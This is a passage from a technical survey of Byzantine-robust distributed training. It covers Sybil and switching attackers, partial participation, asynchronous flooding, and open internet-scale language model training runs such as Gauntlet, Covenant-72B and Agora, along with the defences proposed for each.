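In the earlier example with 160 workers, a tally for each worker could distinguish the two problems because the same 32 workers sent every rare value in problem B. If attackers can instead control a new random group of 32 in each round, each of the 160 workers sends the rare value about 33 times in 1,000 rounds, just as in problem A, so the tallies no longer distinguish the two problems.

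### Registration and fake identities

Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. This stops a worker from posing as another worker, or as many workers at once (a Sybil attack). Without registration, the limit of one half on δ means little, because one person with 61 accounts can outnumber 60 honest volunteers.

Registration also stops attackers from discarding a bad record. In the earlier example with a tolerance of 4√t, a false shift of 0.3 exceeds the tolerance after about 178 rounds. Without registration, an attacker could rejoin under a new name every 170 rounds and never exceed it. The server could ignore newcomers until they have a record, but this would waste the work of honest ones.

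Registration does not help when an attacker takes over an honest machine midway through training. Guarantees for fixed identities still cover this case if the server counts every worker that is ever compromised as Byzantine, because they allow a Byzantine worker to behave honestly for any length of time. Suppose an attacker controls one of 100 workers at a time and moves to a new one every 1,000 rounds. Only 1% of workers are Byzantine at any moment, but after 50,000 rounds half of them have been compromised, and the guarantees no longer apply.

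A long honest record also delays detection. After 10,000 honest rounds, a shift of 0.3 takes about 1,425 more rounds to exceed the tolerance, unless the server resets its sums as SafeguardSGD does.

### Workers that switch sides

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) studied how much switching a method can withstand in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*. Their method, DynaBRO, replaces the long record with several gradients that each worker computes at the same parameters within one round. The server uses nothing from earlier rounds, so workers can switch between honest and Byzantine from one round to the next without doing extra harm. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because each worker must remain either honest or Byzantine while it computes several gradients in a row.

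A simple version would have every worker compute a huge mini-batch in every round. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that this would need on the order of T gradients per worker per round. They avoid most of that cost with a multilevel estimator:

1. The server draws a random level J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2^J gradients at the current parameters.
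3. The server averages each worker's first gradient alone, its first 2^(J−1) gradients, and all 2^J of them. It applies a robust rule to each of these three sets of averages, which gives ĝ_0, ĝ_{J−1} and ĝ_J.
4. It takes a step with ĝ_0 + 2^J(ĝ_J − ĝ_{J−1}). If 2^J is greater than T, it uses ĝ_0 alone.

Suppose attackers can bias the result by 0.3/√N when each worker averages N gradients. The bias is then 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.11 for one, two, four and eight gradients. The server makes the correction for level J with probability 2^(−J) and multiplies it by 2^J, so these factors cancel on average. For T = 8 rounds, the expected bias is 0.30 − 0.09 − 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.11, the same as if every worker computed eight gradients per round, although each computes only about three on average. For 10,000 rounds, each worker computes about 13 gradients per round on average, and the expected bias is the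 same as with a batch of 8,192. However, the estimate's variance grows with log T.

If workers switch only between rounds, this analysis requires only finite variance, and the convergence rate matches that of worker momentum up to logarithmic factors. Switching within a round is more dangerous because a worker that turns Byzantine for just one of 1,024 gradients can distort the difference ĝ_J − ĝ_{J−1}, which the server then multiplies by 1,024. DynaBRO therefore uses the correction only if the difference is below a threshold proportional to V/√(2^J), where V bounds the length of the noise. The theorem assumes bounded noise because of this check, although Dorfman and colleagues say that the analysis could extend to sub-Gaussian noise.

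Rounds that contain a switch add an error proportional to their share of all rounds. The method still converges if the number of these rounds grows more slowly than the total, T, and its convergence rate is unchanged if there are about √T of them. That would be about 100 in a run of 10,000 rounds, but the constants are large. With 25 workers, those 100 rounds add more than 200V²(2κ + 1/n) to the bound on the squared gradient, so the theorem shows how the error scales but doesn't give a useful limit for a run of this length.

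### Why switching defeats worker momentum

Dorfman and colleagues also constructed an attack that defeats worker momentum with about as many switches as DynaBRO can withstand. The workers form three equal groups, and one group is Byzantine at a time. The attackers add a false vector v to the running averages of the first group, then move to the second after 1/(3a) rounds and to the third after another 1/(3a). When they return to the first group, its averages still contain about half of v. Every message the server receives therefore has a large bias in the same direction, which no robust rule can remove.

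At a = 0.01, the attackers move about every 33 rounds, or 300 times in 10,000 rounds. The attack works because workers that become honest again keep their corrupted averages. A worker that knew it had been compromised could reset its average, but after a hidden fault or break-in, it may not know.

The experiments support the concern about long averages. On MNIST, Dorfman and colleagues used 17 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and drew a new random set of attackers every K rounds. Worker momentum failed at K = 100 with a = 0.01, but still did well at K = 20 with a = 0.1. The multilevel method was stable at every K of 5 or more.

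In tests on CIFAR-10, workers turned Byzantine at random for fixed periods, and all methods used the same total number of gradients. Momentum with a = 0.1 did slightly better than the multilevel method when about 9% of workers were Byzantine on average. The multilevel method did much better when the average was about a third and Byzantine workers sometimes formed a majority. The tests left out the check on the size of the correction, so they do not cover switching within a round.

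### When a random sample has too many attackers

In federated learning with many workers, the server usually picks only a random sample of them for each round. Even if honest workers are a large majority overall, they can be a minority in the sample.

Suppose the server picks 10 of 100 workers, of whom 20 are Byzantine. The probability of drawing exactly k Byzantine workers is

C(20, k)·C(80, 10 − k)/C(100, 10)

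where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding this up for k from 5 to 10 gives 2.55%. In 1,000 rounds, the server should therefore expect about 25 samples in which at least half the workers are Byzantine. About four of these have six or more, a strict majority. If the server uses plain robust aggregation on each sample, a single such round can ruin the model.

A rule set to tolerate two attackers among ten can fail much more often, because about 32% of samples contain three or more. Larger samples quickly reduce the risk. With 20 workers per round, at least half are Byzantine in only about 6 of every 10,000 rounds. Worker momentum alone doesn't solve the problem, since a Byzantine majority can send any values.

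### Clipping gradient differences

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, limit how far any sample can move the server's estimate. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, builds on Byz-VR-MARINA, in which workers usually send gradient differences. The server clips each difference to length

λ = 2L‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖

applies a robust rule and adds the result to its last estimate. If each sample's loss has smoothness constant L, the true gradient changes by at most half this length. Even if every worker in the sample is Byzantine, the estimate moves by at most a fixed multiple of λ, which shrinks as the steps get shorter.

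Errors can still build up, so the server occasionally requests full gradients from a larger sample of workers. This sample must be large enough for the robust rule to work even if it includes every Byzantine worker. With 20 Byzantine workers and a rule that tolerates 40%, the sample needs 50 workers.

The bound on the squared gradient falls as 1/T, apart from the usual error from differences between workers' data, but the theorem holds only for small learning rates. With 10 workers per ordinary round, full gradients in 1.6% of rounds, no compression, and the rule's constants set to 1, the learning rate can be at most about 1/(1,800L).

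Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method by training a logistic regression with 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, and sampling four per round. Whenever three or four of the sampled workers were Byzantine, they used their majority to push the model back towards its starting point. This happens in only about 3% of rounds, but without clipping the model stayed near the start. With clipping, it converged exponentially to the exact solution. All workers had the full dataset, which is the easiest case.

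A simpler version for neural networks uses no full gradients and clips the difference between each worker's momentum and the server's last estimate. It withstood the same attack on MNIST, but it has no convergence proof.

### Delayed Momentum Aggregation

The server can also aggregate messages from all workers in every round, even when some are absent. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) propose DeMoA, in which the server stores each worker's latest momentum and reuses it when that worker is absent. The robust rule then receives one vector per worker in every round, so the Byzantine share is always δ, regardless of which workers are sampled.

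Let p be the probability that a worker takes part in a round. Its momentum is updated as follows:

- if it takes part, m_i becomes (1 − ap)m_i + a·g_i
- if it is absent, m_i becomes (1 − ap)m_i

On average this is ordinary momentum with weight ap on the new gradient. Otsuka and colleagues show that the alternative of leaving absent workers' momentum unchanged adds variance in proportion to the squared length of the stored vector.

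Random participation still makes honest messages differ. Suppose all honest workers have the same constant gradient and no noise. With a = p = 0.1, their stored vectors vary by about 21% of the gradient's length, depending on which workers took part recently. At a = 0.01, they vary by about 7%.

The theorem assumes finite variance and allows workers to have different data. The permanent error is of order cδζ², the same as with full participation. The other terms depend on pT, so if workers take part in a tenth of the rounds, training needs about ten times as many rounds. The theorem also sets p to 1 in the first round, so every worker has to be available at the start.

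Its limit on the Byzantine share is

δ < 1/(60c(B² + a(1 − p)))

or one half if that is smaller. Otsuka and colleagues give an example with c = 10, a = 1 and B = 0. At p = 0.1 the limit is then 0.19%, far below the 20% in their experiments. They call the condition mild because the limit does not fall to zero as participation becomes rare, but it would allow only one attacker among about 540 workers. Longer averages help: at a = 0.01 the limit rises to about 18.5%.

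The CIFAR-10 tests used ten workers, two of them Byzantine. Each worker took part in a given round with probability 0.1, so rounds had one worker on average, and a Byzantine majority should occur in about 9% of them. Robust rules applied only to the current sample failed within the first epoch. With centered clipping as its robust rule, DeMoA had the highest accuracy in most settings, while the clipping method of Malinovsky and colleagues was usually stable but less accurate. DeMoA did poorly with some other robust rules, and Otsuka and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of attackers than those rules can tolerate.

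DeMoA also depends on workers returning reasonably often. If a server samples 100 phones per round from a million, each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds. A phone's stored momentum then comes from very old parameters and contains too few gradients for averaging to remove much noise.

### Late gradients

In asynchronous training, the server updates the model whenever a worker's gradient arrives, without waiting for a whole round, and sends that worker the new parameters. Slow machines no longer hold up fast ones, but many gradients arrive late. With 25 equally fast workers, a gradient is typically about 25 updates old when the server receives it. The resulting error makes attackers harder to detect.

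Speed also changes each worker's influence. If five of 25 workers are Byzantine and four times as fast as the others, they send half of all updates. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) therefore limits the Byzantine share of updates instead of the share of workers. In its method, each worker uses momentum-based variance reduction to average its whole history of gradients. The server keeps the latest average from every worker and weights it by the number of updates that worker has sent.

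These weights give a lower variance than equal weights. If one honest worker has averaged 900 gradients and another 100, giving the two averages equal weight leaves a variance of 0.0028σ². Weighting them by 900 and 100 leaves 0.001σ², the same as averaging all 1,000 gradients.

The guarantee holds for convex losses if the variance is finite, the sample losses are smooth and every worker has the same data distribution. λ is now the Byzantine share of updates and must be at most one third. Ignoring constants, the number of updates needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1 + λn. For 25 workers and λ = 0.2, this is a sixfold increase, as in the earlier example for worker momentum.

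The delays must not depend on the data, a condition that can fail if longer texts take longer to process. Each worker's longest delay must also be at most K times its shortest, and part of the noise term in the bound grows like K². If a phone usually responds in one minute but sometimes takes 100, that part is 10,000 times larger than it would be with constant delays.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, weighted rules were consistently more accurate than unweighted ones. The corrected averages did about as well as ordinary momentum, and both generally did better than plain SGD.

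### Attackers who flood the server

Weighting workers by their number of updates gives attackers more influence if they send more updates. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* that assuming a limit on the Byzantine share of updates excludes the main danger, which is that a malicious worker can flood the server with messages.

The Throttle method gives a worker's first update in a round the weight 1/n, and its later ones 1/q, 1/q² and so on. A round ends when every worker has sent at least one update. The total weight of one worker's updates in a round is below 1/n + 1/(q − 1), however many it sends.

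This cap is tight only for large q. With 25 workers and q = 1.1, one worker's total weight can approach 10, compared with 1 for everyone's first updates combined. The bound on the squared gradient also contains a lasting error of up to order G²f²/(q − 1)², where f is the number of Byzantine workers and G limits the length of every stochastic gradient. This error is small only if q − 1 is much larger than f, which brings the method close to waiting for everyone. The printed algorithm also has no time limit for a round, so a Byzantine worker that sends nothing can stall training, because the weights of the other workers' repeated updates shrink towards zero.

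Otsuka and colleagues trained on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and let attackers send up to 94% of all updates. Throttle was more accurate overall than the other asynchronous methods under this flooding. But under the *Fall of Empires* attack it reached only about 60% accuracy, while two methods with momentum reached 94% and 96%. Throttle keeps no record of individual workers from one round to the next. Otsuka and colleagues expect momentum to narrow the gap, but combining it with late gradients is difficult.

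### One stored vector per worker

DeMoA and the method of Dahan and Levy both require the server to store a vector for each worker, the same length as the model's parameter vector. With ordinary worker momentum, the workers store these vectors instead.

For a network with 11 million parameters, one vector takes 44 megabytes at four bytes per number. Storing one vector per worker takes 4.4 gigabytes for 100 workers, which a server can easily hold, but 44 terabytes for a million phones. Dahan and Levy describe the extra memory as a necessary trade-off, because resisting attackers requires information from all workers. Throttle avoids storing these vectors by keeping only a counter for each worker and a shared clipping centre.

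### Training open to anyone on the internet

Since 2025, several projects have trained language models on computers that anyone could contribute over the internet. These projects kept less detailed records than the methods above. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a live training run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model that participants could join without central registration or approval. They sent compressed pseudo-gradients, which are the changes in their model parameters after some local training. A system called Gauntlet compared these contributions and rewarded the useful ones through a blockchain.

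*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports using Gauntlet for a 72-billion-parameter model. In each round, a validator tests some of the participants' updates on a small amount of data. It also runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether their model is in sync with the main one. Because these tests are noisy, the validator keeps a ranking of participants over time and uses it to help choose whose updates to use. Gauntlet therefore uses history in the form of scores instead of gradients.

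A score can expose a participant whose updates repeatedly fail to reduce the loss. It is less useful for detecting a small false shift, since the shifted update may still reduce the loss almost as much as an honest one. A backdoor may not affect the score if the test data don't contain its trigger. Like other reputation scores, it is vulnerable to participants who behave honestly at first.

As a further defence, the project scales updates relative to their median length, so that no participant can dominate the average with a very large one. Scaling doesn't restrict an update's direction. If 10% of the chosen participants send the opposite of the honest update, the average shrinks to 80% of its proper length. Scaling followed by averaging is therefore not a robust rule in the theory's sense, which allows no error when all honest messages agree. Protection against false directions has to come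 from the validator's choice of participants.

Each participant also receives its own subset of the data, though these subsets may overlap. *Covenant-72B* says this helps prevent participants from copying one another, which is the tactic used in the mimic attack.

Other open projects divide the work differently. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), participants hold different layers of the model and pass intermediate results to one another. Validators continually measure each participant's contribution, and the system pays participants in proportion to their work. A dishonest participant in such a system can falsify the intermediate results that others depend on, and a robust average of gradients would not correct the damage.

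*Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and a few machines run by the organisers. The design treats machines joining and leaving without warning as a normal part of each training step. This handles missing messages, which are easier to deal with than false ones. Storing a full-size vector for each of the 330 machines would take about 11 terabytes.

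These runs only partly meet the theory's conditions. Public training text makes it possible to give participants similar data and check their work, which federated learning on private data usually doesn't allow. But with open enrolment, nobody can verify that fewer than half the participants are Byzantine, or that each account belongs to a different person. A ranking gives participants a reason to keep their accounts, but it doesn't guarantee that the same person still controls them. Gauntlet also relies on an honest validator, much as the theory relies on an honest server. Most of the proofs concern single gradients with finite variance, while pseudo-gradients combine several local steps, and the noise in language models may have very heavy tails.
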